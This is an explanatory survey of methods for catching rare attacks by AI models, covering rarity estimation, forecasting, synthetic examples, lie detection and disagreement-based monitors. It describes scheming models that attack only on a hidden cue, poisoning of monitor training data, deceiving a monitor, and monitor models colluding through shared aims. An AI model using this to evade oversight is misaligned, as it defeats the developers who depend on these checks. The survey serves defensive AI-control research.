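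When attacks are rare, splitting them among classifiers leaves each one with few to learn from. If the developer splits the 100 attacks among ten classifiers, each gets ten, and even a unanimous vote is safe against only four poisoned examples, because five could produce a tie. A unanimous vote of fifty classifiers could withstand 24, but each classifier would have to learn from two attacks. Some of the probes in the last section learned simple targets from a handful of positives, so two attacks may be enough if the attacks are very similar.

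A developer could also use contradictions in the data. Blanc and colleagues study training methods that ignore any pair of identical examples with opposite labels. This is a natural way to handle noise, but in the derivation above it would discard every example of the attack. Blanc and colleagues also describe a method that treats such a pair as a clue, because the adversary must have produced at least one of the two. A developer could likewise send contradictory examples to an engineer to investigate thoroughly. A cautious adversary would avoid exact copies, so the developer would have to look for near matches too.

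An investigation of this sort produces a label that the developer can trust, and so does an attack that its own staff wrote. In the worst case described above, one such label for the disputed type of action is more useful than another 10 million unverified records. But staff can write only the types of attack that someone has thought of.

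## Experiments that estimate behaviour too rare to sample

A developer who can't find enough attacks in the records, or think of every type of attack when writing examples by hand, could try to learn about them from the model itself. Some researchers estimate how often a model would do something that nobody has yet seen it do. Others try to make the model produce realistic examples of the behaviour, which a monitor could learn from. None of these experiments involved a model that was trying to hide anything, so how well they apply to deliberate attacks is partly a matter of judgement.

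### Low-probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem of *low-probability estimation*. It has three ingredients:

- a model, *M*
- an input distribution, *D*, which is an exact rule for drawing random inputs
- a test, *C*, that gives 1 if an output shows the behaviour in question and 0 if it doesn't

The task is to estimate the probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 for an input *x* drawn from *D*, when that probability is too small to measure by plain sampling. A sample of 65,000 inputs can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 billion from one a billion times smaller, because in either case it will almost certainly contain no examples of the behaviour.

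One solution is *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the behaviour is more common and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a model sometimes attacks when a prompt mentions a merger, and 1 prompt in 100,000 does. The developer draws 1,000 prompts from a mix in which half mention a merger. Mergers are 50,000 times as common in this mix as in real use, so each attack counts as 1/50,000 of an attack. If the model attacks on 100 of the 1,000 prompts, the estimated attack rate is 0.1 ÷ 50,000, or 1 in 500,000. An ordinary sample of 1,000 prompts would have only a 1% chance of containing even one merger.

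The developer has to know that mergers matter. Wu and Hilton automated this step by calculating how much each possible word change would raise the model's internal score for the target output, then favouring the words that raised it most.

Their other solution, *activation extrapolation*, estimates how likely the behaviour is without finding any input that causes it. Similarly, a survey that includes no left-handed person over two metres tall can still be used to estimate how common such people are. If 1 person in 10 is left-handed, 1 in 1,000 is that tall, and the two traits are unrelated, then 1 person in 10,000 has both. Wu and Hilton split the model's activations on each input into two parts, paired every first part with every second part, and counted how many combinations would produce the target output. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate will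 be wrong if the two parts are related.

The researchers tested both approaches on models with one, two and four layers, very small even by 2024 standards. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and the behaviour was producing one particular next token. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and they checked them with about 4.3 billion samples. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were better than plain sampling.

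*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has since extended importance sampling to complete answers. Its method draws answers to a fixed query from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, then reweights them to match the original model's probabilities. It can estimate the probability of a harmful answer when that probability is about 1 in 10,000, using 500 samples. The same number of ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer.

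### Hidden cues

Wu and Hilton also considered a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. They suggested using an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive after release. The developer would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action under that distribution. "Catastrophic" would have to be defined so strictly that the model couldn't take such an action by accident.

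The estimate would have to reach extremely low probabilities, because a wider distribution makes each particular cue rarer. Importance sampling would also work poorly if the cue were like a password, since nothing would guide the search towards it. Wu and Hilton compare this difficulty with SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output isn't feasible, but treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

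The main argument for activation extrapolation is that it could in principle detect a risk of attack without anyone finding the cue, although it was the less accurate approach in the tests. But the method has to infer what the model would do on unusual inputs from the model's activations on ordinary ones. If the part of the model responsible for an attack stays inactive until the cue appears, the ordinary activations may contain no sign of it.

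### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published a different method in July 2026. It breaks a very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Draw a population of random activations and score each by how close the model comes to producing the target output.
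2. Set a threshold that a fair share of the population passes, and discard the rest.
3. Replace the discarded activations with copies of the survivors.
4. Change the copies slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes one below the threshold.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until enough of the population reaches the target, then multiply together the shares that passed at each step.

If one activation in ten passes at each of five steps, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Each step needs only a 1-in-10 event, so researchers don't have to keep sampling until a 1-in-100,000 event occurs.

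Parulekar and Liu used the same small models and single-token targets as the 2024 experiments. They also changed how to score the estimates. Under the earlier rule, an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* incurred a loss of

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the search-based methods often gave zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by rescaling each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, but a developer couldn't do that for a real risk whose probability is unknown.

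The new rule takes every probability *t* between the estimate and the truth, divides its distance from the truth by (*t* + *ε*)^*α*, and adds up the results. The small constant *ε* keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent *α* sets how heavily the rule penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. The penalties are about equal when *α* is 1.5, and underestimates are penalised more when *α* is higher.

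The best method depended on *α*. At *α* = 1.5, the splitting method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. At *α* = 2, activation extrapolation did better than splitting because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably rather overestimate the risk of a catastrophe than underestimate it, and so might reasonably prefer activation extrapolation even though it is less accurate.

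Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not safety guarantees. The method starts from a simplified statistical description of ordinary activations, and some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any text a user could type. Nobody has tested the method on modern models.

Splitting can also work without access to a model's activations. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied it to prompts and responses in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, testing 10 open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With as few as 200 evaluations, they measured the chance of extremely long responses and, on the open-weight models, extremely repetitive ones. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

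Length is a convenient measure because a 2,000-word response is visibly closer to 10,000 words than a 50-word response is. Many attacks have no such intermediate stages. Finding one is like opening a five-digit combination lock that gives no sign until all five digits are right, which may take 100,000 tries. If the lock clicked at each correct digit, a thief would need at most 50. A clumsy attack might have intermediate stages, because the model comes close to it in many situations, but an attack that depends on a single hidden cue might have none. Splitting would then be no better than plain sampling.

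### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts rare behaviours in a large deployment from a small set of test queries. A query can be risky even if the model's first response to it is harmless, so the method uses each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of up to 1 in 10,000, but an ordinary test would almost always record it as safe.

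The forecast has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, *p*, of every test query.
2. Rank the queries. The *extreme quantile* *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only 1 query in *n* reaches, so it is a reasonable forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries.
3. Convert the ten highest probabilities into scores, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).
4. Fit a straight line, ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*.
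5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment and convert the score back into a probability, *p* = e^(−e^(−*ψ*)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel distribution, for which the relationship in step 4 is approximately straight at the extreme end.

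For a small invented example, suppose that a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest has one of 1 in 100,000. If the ten highest scores lie on a straight line, the forecast is

| Number of prompts | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.44 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
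| 10,000 | −2.00 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 | −1.77 | about 1 in 360 |
| 1 million | −1.55 | about 1 in 110 |
| 10 million | −1.33 | about 1 in 43 |

The score rises by 0.22 with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. An ordinary audit with one response per prompt would almost certainly have found nothing, and the rule of three would have given only an upper limit. The forecast gives an estimate because it uses the differences between prompts that all looked safe.

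### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments tested whether models would reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries on each subject. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would be, then compared the forecast with the actual result. The models tested, all now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of each from before safety training.

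Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. This is a substantial improvement for a safety forecast, since an underestimate gives false reassurance.

Some forecasts were far off, however. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can change its slope considerably.

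The experiments closest to scheming involved misaligned actions. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a user's first message, such as an instruction to act as a medical assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy its own weights elsewhere. On questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the likelier one, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 1.9 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in less structured situations.

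Elicitation probabilities are also hard to measure for realistic attacks. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. An agent could sabotage a program in thousands of ways, so the developer would have to sample many responses to each prompt and inspect them. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with 100 to 500 responses per query. With 500 responses, the estimate for a query whose true elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 will usually be zero.

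### Forecasts of deliberate attacks

Two imaginary models show when a forecast of this kind would fail. Both attack once in 100,000 actions, as in the running example.

The first model chooses at random whether to attack, with the same odds on every task, so each prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000. If the developer can measure a probability that small, the forecast will be right, and adding up the risk over 10 million actions gives the expected 100 attacks. Jones and colleagues found similar cases in their misuse experiments, where the total risk was high although no single query was especially risky.

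The second model always attacks when it sees a certain cue, which appears in 1 prompt in 100,000, and never attacks otherwise. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of not including the cue. If it doesn't, every measured elicitation probability is zero or reflects only accidental failures, so the forecast is reassuring. In deployment, however, about 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of 100%. The method assumes that risk changes smoothly, but here it jumps abruptly, and the ten highest scores in the test give no sign of the jump.

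Testing more prompts would eventually reveal this cue, but it would not reveal a cue that appears only in real use. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study cases where the distributions differ. They checked their forecasts against further synthetic queries rather than production traffic. At least one developer has since checked its own forecasts against production traffic.

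It may be difficult for a model to attack only when the cue is present. If its inclination to attack also slightly affects its responses to prompts that resemble the cue, some elicitation probabilities will be above zero and the forecast may reveal the risk. Researchers could test whether this happens by building models with known cues and hiding the cues from the forecasters.

### Drawing realistic examples

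An estimate of the attack rate doesn't give a monitor anything to learn from. For that, the developer needs examples of what the model's attacks look like. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compared methods for producing such examples in November 2026. They call the goal *behaviour posterior sampling*, which means drawing from the outputs a model would give, restricted to those that show the behaviour. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of an output *y*, and *p*(*S*) is the total probability of the behaviour, the probability of drawing *y* should be

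- *p*(*y*) / *p*(*S*) if *y* shows the behaviour
- zero if it doesn't

If 30% of a model's attacks are changes to settings files, 30% of the sampled attacks should be too. A developer can get a perfect sample by running the model repeatedly and keeping only the runs that show the behaviour, but if that happens once in 100,000 runs, each example takes 100,000 runs on average. The methods in the comparison try to build a *sampler*, usually an altered copy of the model, that produces the behaviour much more often without changing what the behaviour looks like.

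To have something to compare the samplers with, Xun and colleagues generated 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts with a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They chose seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, and made 21 tasks with probabilities from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. They measured

- how many times a method had to run the model to build its sampler
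- how often the sampler produced the behaviour, with 10% as the minimum
- coverage, or how well its examples included everything the original model would do
- realism, or whether it avoided examples that the original model would hardly ever produce

The baseline simply ran the original model until it had collected some real examples, then fine-tuned the model on them. None of the five earlier training methods in the comparison was more efficient than this baseline. One of them had slightly better realism at its largest budget, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Most of the failures were on the rarest tasks, where the methods found few examples to learn from.

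Methods that needed less compute told the model to show the behaviour or adjusted its activations to encourage it. They did better than the baseline when the number of model runs was small, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, and the baseline matched them after about a million. In one task, the model had to explain what "get sandbagged" means, and the target behaviour was an answer containing a swear word. When the original model swore, it typically did so while explaining the phrase. In the published samples, a model with a specially chosen prompt swore at the user instead, and one with adjusted activations produced near-gibberish.

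The methods that used less compute were still unrealistic on larger models, with 27 billion and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two more complicated behaviours than on the main tasks. Recognising these behaviours required an AI judge, and one of them was falsely claiming to have a body.

### Whether the examples could train a monitor

A good sampler could ease the shortage of positive examples for training monitors, though Xun and colleagues did not train any monitors. The running example has at most 100 attacks, while a sampler with a hit rate of 10% would produce about 1,000 in 10,000 attempts. If the sampler were accurate, its attacks would also resemble the model's own more closely than examples written by staff do.

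If the sampler had poor coverage and left out the subtle attacks, the monitor would learn to catch only the crude ones. If its attacks were unrealistic, the equivalent of near-gibberish, the monitor could learn to recognise that flaw and still score well on a test made of examples from the same sampler. A developer should therefore also test the monitor on real attacks, however few there are.

The developer would also need a way to tell which outputs are attacks. A text search can find the word "goblin", but if a program could recognise subtle sabotage as easily, the developer could use that program as the monitor. The method would be more useful when the check is reliable but slow, such as a day's investigation by an engineer. The developer could check 1,000 likely attacks this way, but not 10 million actions.

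The most successful method still needs real examples of the behaviour to start from. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 runs, a million runs of the model would yield about ten examples, and the developer would have to find them.

Samplers can also be used to estimate the attack rate by importance sampling. Xun and colleagues tried this with 960 outputs from each sampler. Worryingly, the samplers whose behaviour differed most from the original model's mostly underestimated the rate. Even the most accurate estimates, from the baseline on its largest budget, were off by a factor of about four on average.

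Each task in the benchmark uses a fixed prompt, so the benchmark leaves out a problem that a deliberate attacker would add. If a model attacks only when it sees a cue that the prompt doesn't contain, there may be no attacks for a sampler to imitate. Xun and colleagues point out that the sampler could also generate the prompts, with another model playing the user. It could then search for cues, but the simulated user would have to produce the right one. Training the model to attack without the cue would produce attacks, but they might be ones the training taught it rather than ones it would have chosen.

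## Experiments on detectors that do not depend on recorded attacks

Even the best sampler in the last section needed a few real examples to start from. A developer with no recorded attacks can write some, or search where attacks are most likely. The developer can also compare a model's output with its other outputs for the same task, or with another model's, and treat disagreement as a warning. Nearly all the evidence on such comparisons comes from research on honest mistakes.

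### Writing examples and searching for them

A developer can ask a language model to write a thousand transcripts in which an agent sabotages its task and a thousand in which it does the same tasks honestly. Nobody has to label the transcripts afterward, because the developer specified which kind each should be. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring*, published in March 2026, studied monitors that were built with synthetic data to detect scheming. But these labels record only what the developer asked for, and a scheming model might do something else. Generated examples can also be unrealistic, as PosteriorBench found.

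Enriched search looks for real examples in the records of a deployment. OpenAI describes its method LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) as a combination of logistic classifiers and reasoning models that identifies high-value data for safety evaluations. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. In general, a repeated search with these ingredients could work as follows:

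1. A reasoning model, which is slow but fairly accurate, judges a small batch of records.
2. A logistic regression learns which embeddings go with the problems it found.
3. The logistic regression, which needs very little computing, scores all the other records.
4. The reasoning model judges the records with the highest scores, and the process starts again with these judgements added.

Suppose such a search put 80 of the 100 attacks in the running example among the 10,000 highest-scoring actions. One person could read those actions in about five months, and one in 125 would be an attack. A random batch of the same size would contain 0.1 attacks on average. But the logistic regression needs examples of attacks to learn from, and the first batch will probably contain none. The developer could train it first on synthetic attacks, and it would then find real attacks that resemble them.

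OpenAI has also used AI judges to examine conversations in which the user's sentiment gets worse. The judges diagnose what the model may have done wrong and group the results by theme. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Doubling the rate helps if a problem occurs in one conversation in 100, but for an attack that occurs once in 100,000 actions, it raises the rate only to 1 in 50,000. The judges found some problems that users apparently could not perceive, but a user who doesn't notice an attack has no reason to become unhappy about it.

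Another approach changes the model that produces the examples. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* is about unwanted behaviours that training introduces but standard evaluations miss because they are too rare. As the title suggests, the method exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model. Behaviours shared by both versions would presumably stay as rare as before.

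A detector can also select which examples human experts review. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a lie detector sends suspicious responses to expensive, trusted reviewers during data labelling, in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. The rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Calculating this rate requires knowing which responses are deceptive, and researchers may not be able to identify the kind of deception a scheming model would practise.

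### Whether an example is really deception

Smith and colleagues made this argument in November 2025. They focus on *strategic deception*, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label an output as strategic deception, a researcher needs to know the model's beliefs and goals.

An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so someone who knows two of the three can often guess the third. Biologists can be fairly sure that an animal wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. Researchers are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. In an ordinary conversation, the model's only actions are further statements, so researchers have no other behavior to check its statements against.

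Smith and colleagues examined several published tests in which these uncertainties made the labels doubtful. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training data favoured some nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to mislead the monitor, or training may only have given it a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task.

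A model may also treat a test as fiction, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to do with the secret service scene from MASK. To see how common this was, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see various system prompts in real use. All of them except Gemma, a smaller model, found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts that real developers had written. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. These results don't show that a model thinks about realism without being asked.

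In another test, researchers tried to provoke a lie by telling the model that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a biological weapon. They instructed it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model that wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was trying both to refuse and to follow the single-letter instruction, although they allow that it may have wanted to deceive and been unable to hold back the explanation.

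Sometimes the prompt seems to change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When they later told it to stop role-playing, it usually still claimed to be Qwen, and it changed its answer only after extensive questioning and convincing evidence. When the system prompt instead told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the same request was enough to make it say it was Gemini. A researcher who labelled the answers given under the first prompt as lies might therefore be training a detector on sincere mistakes.

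The opposite error also occurs. In one MASK scenario, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know about them. The model admitted that they knew, but it invented a pest-control firm and claimed that the rodents never came near the sanctuary. MASK labelled the answer honest because the model told the truth about the one fact the test checks.

### Ways around the labelling problem

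Smith and colleagues considered five ways around the problem and concluded that all of them were useful but none was enough.

| Approach | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive | Such statements are easier to provoke than strategic deception | Researchers still need to know what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive leaves little doubt | Deception that the model doesn't write about gets a negative label |
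| Train models to misbehave | Researchers choose the behaviour | The model may have learned a reflex |
| Study behaviour outside the laboratory | Agents take actions that may contradict their words | There are more possible explanations for each action |
| Train on simple deception and hope that the detector generalises | This has often worked in machine learning | Researchers can't confirm it without examples of complex deception |

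The most direct way to replace missing attacks is to train models to misbehave, because researchers can then produce as many examples as they like. For example, they can train a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. But the model may do this as a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything, so a detector that catches it might fail on a model that deceives to achieve a goal.

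Researchers can also train a model on invented documents so that it comes to believe something false, and then have it lie about that belief. They must still check that the training worked, because studies have found that it sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible. If the model has also learned to hide the belief, they can't check by asking. A partial solution is to choose a belief that affects behaviour. Researchers have trained models to believe that the user is a man or a woman and to hide that belief, and it still changed how the models responded.

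It is reasonable to be more optimistic about detecting known falsehoods. Smith and colleagues accept that if a model answers consistently when asked about a plain fact in many different ways in a neutral setting, this is good evidence of what it believes. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines lie detection in terms of single statements and argues that a model's internal representations are a more promising source of evidence than its outputs. However, an agent that hides a flaw in a program may not need to say anything false unless someone asks about it.

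Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labelled examples. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying helps, so each should win half the time. If one of them is given a lie detector and then wins more often, the detector must be providing useful information. The game needs careful design, because a detector could learn to recognise a player's role instead of its lies. This could happen in the party game Werewolf, where the werewolves have to lie and the villagers mostly don't.

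The critique matters most for detectors of hidden intentions. A monitor that flags harmful actions has an easier task, since a reviewer can often tell that a change to a settings file is dangerous without knowing why the model made it. The critique is more serious for monitors of subtle attacks, which look like ordinary mistakes.

### Disagreement between repeated outputs

AI-control researchers have proposed two methods that do not need recorded attacks. One is resampling, which means drawing further outputs from a model for the same input. The other is untrusted monitoring, in which a model that may itself be scheming watches another model. Research on ordinary mistakes provides evidence about the ideas behind both.

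A model that doesn't know an answer may give a different one each time. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model might name the right protein mutation on one occasion and a similar-sounding wrong one on the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a detector:

1. Put the same question to the model ten times.
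2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model decides.
3. Calculate the *semantic entropy*, −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*), where *P*(*c*) is the probability of an answer in group *c* and the sum runs over all the groups.

In the simplest version, *P*(*c*) is the share of the ten answers that fall in group *c*. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, it is 0.80, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, so varied wording alone doesn't make a model seem uncertain.

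Farquhar and colleagues tested this with six models and five sets of questions. Semantic entropy, which uses no labelled mistakes, had an average AUC of 0.79 at separating wrong answers from right ones. Entropy calculated from the wording scored 0.69. A logistic regression trained on labelled mistakes also scored 0.69, and did worse on types of question it had not seen in training.

To detect a rare attack, a developer would need to compare the original output with new outputs for the same task, not just measure the entropy of the new ones. If a model attacks at random once in 100,000 actions, ten new outputs will contain an attack only about once in 10,000 tries, so their entropy would not show whether the original was an attack. But if the original was an attack, it would differ from all ten. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar comparison with biographies written by GPT-4, checking each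 of 150 factual claims against three new answers to a question that the claim would have answered.

However, harmless outputs also differ, because an agent can write a correct program in many ways. An unusual program may therefore be innocent. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) acknowledges that disagreement is not necessarily a sign of uncertainty when a question has several correct answers. At the attack rate in the running example, a detector with an AUC of 0.79 would also raise far more false alerts than true ones.

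### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary mistakes. They explicitly excluded common misconceptions learned from training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and outputs that systematically mislead the user.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes that a model repeats when sampled again. They compared a model's main answer with 15 further samples and called a wrong answer *self-consistent* if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. They then tested detectors on both kinds of error, using four models and two question sets. The ranges in this table cover all eight combinations.

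| Detector | AUC for errors that vary | AUC for errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probe on the model that answered | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| The same probe combined with a probe on another model | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy performs so poorly on these errors partly by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected them for showing no disagreement between sampled answers. The fall in the probes' scores is more informative, because it suggests that self-consistent errors also look more like correct answers inside the model than other errors do.

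These errors can be very common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) took questions that models had answered falsely and counted how often every sampled answer had the same meaning. The share was 39% on a set of ambiguous questions and 99% on financial summaries. The probabilities of individual tokens often still gave some evidence of the error, since on six of seven data sets the models were typically less certain of their wording when the answer was false. But this doesn't help if a model gives consistent answers and is also confident in their wording.

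*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) lists later refinements of semantic entropy, which measure degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups, estimate the entropy from a model's internal states, or correct for answers missing from a small sample. Most of them still rely on how often different answers appear in samples from one model, so they provide little information when the model always gives the same answer. Other methods vary the question or use another model.

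Disagreement between repeated outputs for the same input can reveal attacks that occur at random. But if a model always attacks when the input contains a certain cue, every output for that input will contain the attack and the outputs will agree, so the attack would look like a self-consistent error.

### Errors that models share

A different model may not have the same misconceptions, so Tan and colleagues added a probe on another model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. For answers by a 7-billion-parameter model, adding a 3-billion-parameter model from a different family raised the AUC only from 0.825 to 0.845. A 70-billion-parameter model from that family raised it to 0.879. But the researchers trained the probes on answers they had already marked right or wrong, and a developer with no recorded attacks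 has no such labels.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions. When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

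These results are consistent with the 9.6%. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues counted every question on which the first model was consistently wrong, including those the second model got right. If the second model gets a fifth of those questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer to half of that fifth, the overlap is 10% by Tan and colleagues' count. A second model can therefore correct many of the first model's mistakes and still tend to give the same wrong answer when it is wrong too.

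The overlap was larger for models from the same company, for models with the same architecture, and for more accurate models, even if different companies had made them. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, the average of 60% in the smaller group would rise to about 74% for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer who wants a second model that is both capable and different may therefore have trouble finding one.

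Using more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

The last figure is more encouraging for monitoring than the result of the vote, because a developer can send any disagreement to a reviewer instead of letting the majority decide. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right in about nine-tenths of the cases where the majority failed, so the reviewer would have received those cases. But the reviewer would also have had to read every question on which the majority was right and at least one model was wrong.

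Comparisons within a model and between models can be combined. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement* added the two kinds of disagreement and found that the total predicted errors better than disagreement within a model alone, across a range of models and data sets. According to the paper, the total will be too low if the models have similar training data or biases.

### When a model judges its own relatives

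Researchers often use a model to mark answers, and usually pick one that didn't write them in case models favour their own outputs. Kim and colleagues found that this precaution may not be enough. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and compared its marks with the correct answers. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

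Shared mistakes can produce this result even if the judge has no preference. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the judge answers 80 correctly. All 20 of the judge's mistakes are on questions the model also gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of those, the judge will mark those 12 answers as right. The model's score rises from 60% to 72%, although the judge applied the same standard to every answer.

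The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they had got the answer wrong. Similarly, a weak monitor could flag a stronger model's good work because the monitor doesn't understand it. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of model and judge against known correct answers. To do this for attacks, a developer would need either recorded attacks, which it lacks, or planted ones.

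### Shared errors and shared aims

A second model can fail to report an attack because it doesn't recognise the attack or because it shares the attacker's aim. It also adds little if it makes the same errors as the first monitor.

A second model that shares the hidden aims of the model it watches may report nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and that the second model catches 90% of attacks if it is honest. On average it catches 81 of the 100 attacks in the running example, but the actual number will be either about 90 or zero. Planted attacks can help a developer measure shared errors, but they are a poor test of shared aims, because a model could report every attack that it recognised as planted.

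Two copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots and any hidden aims. Models from different companies may be less likely to share aims, but the results on correlated errors show that they could still share many blind spots. A much weaker model is perhaps less likely to be scheming, but it will understand less of what the stronger model does.

Evidence about honest errors applies better to some attacks than to others:

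| Cause of a bad output | New outputs from the same model | Output from another model |
|---|---|---|
| A guess | usually differ | usually differs |
| A misconception | usually agree | differs unless the other model has the same misconception |
| An attack made at random | almost always differ | differs unless the other model makes the same attack |
| An attack triggered by a cue in the input | agree | differs unless the other model responds to the cue in the same way |

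The research on errors may overstate one difficulty in detecting attacks. Models probably share misconceptions partly because they learned from many of the same texts. But an attack results from an aim, which the other model may not have. If it lacks that aim and knows how to do the task properly, its output would differ from the attack, even though the two models agree on many wrong answers in a quiz.

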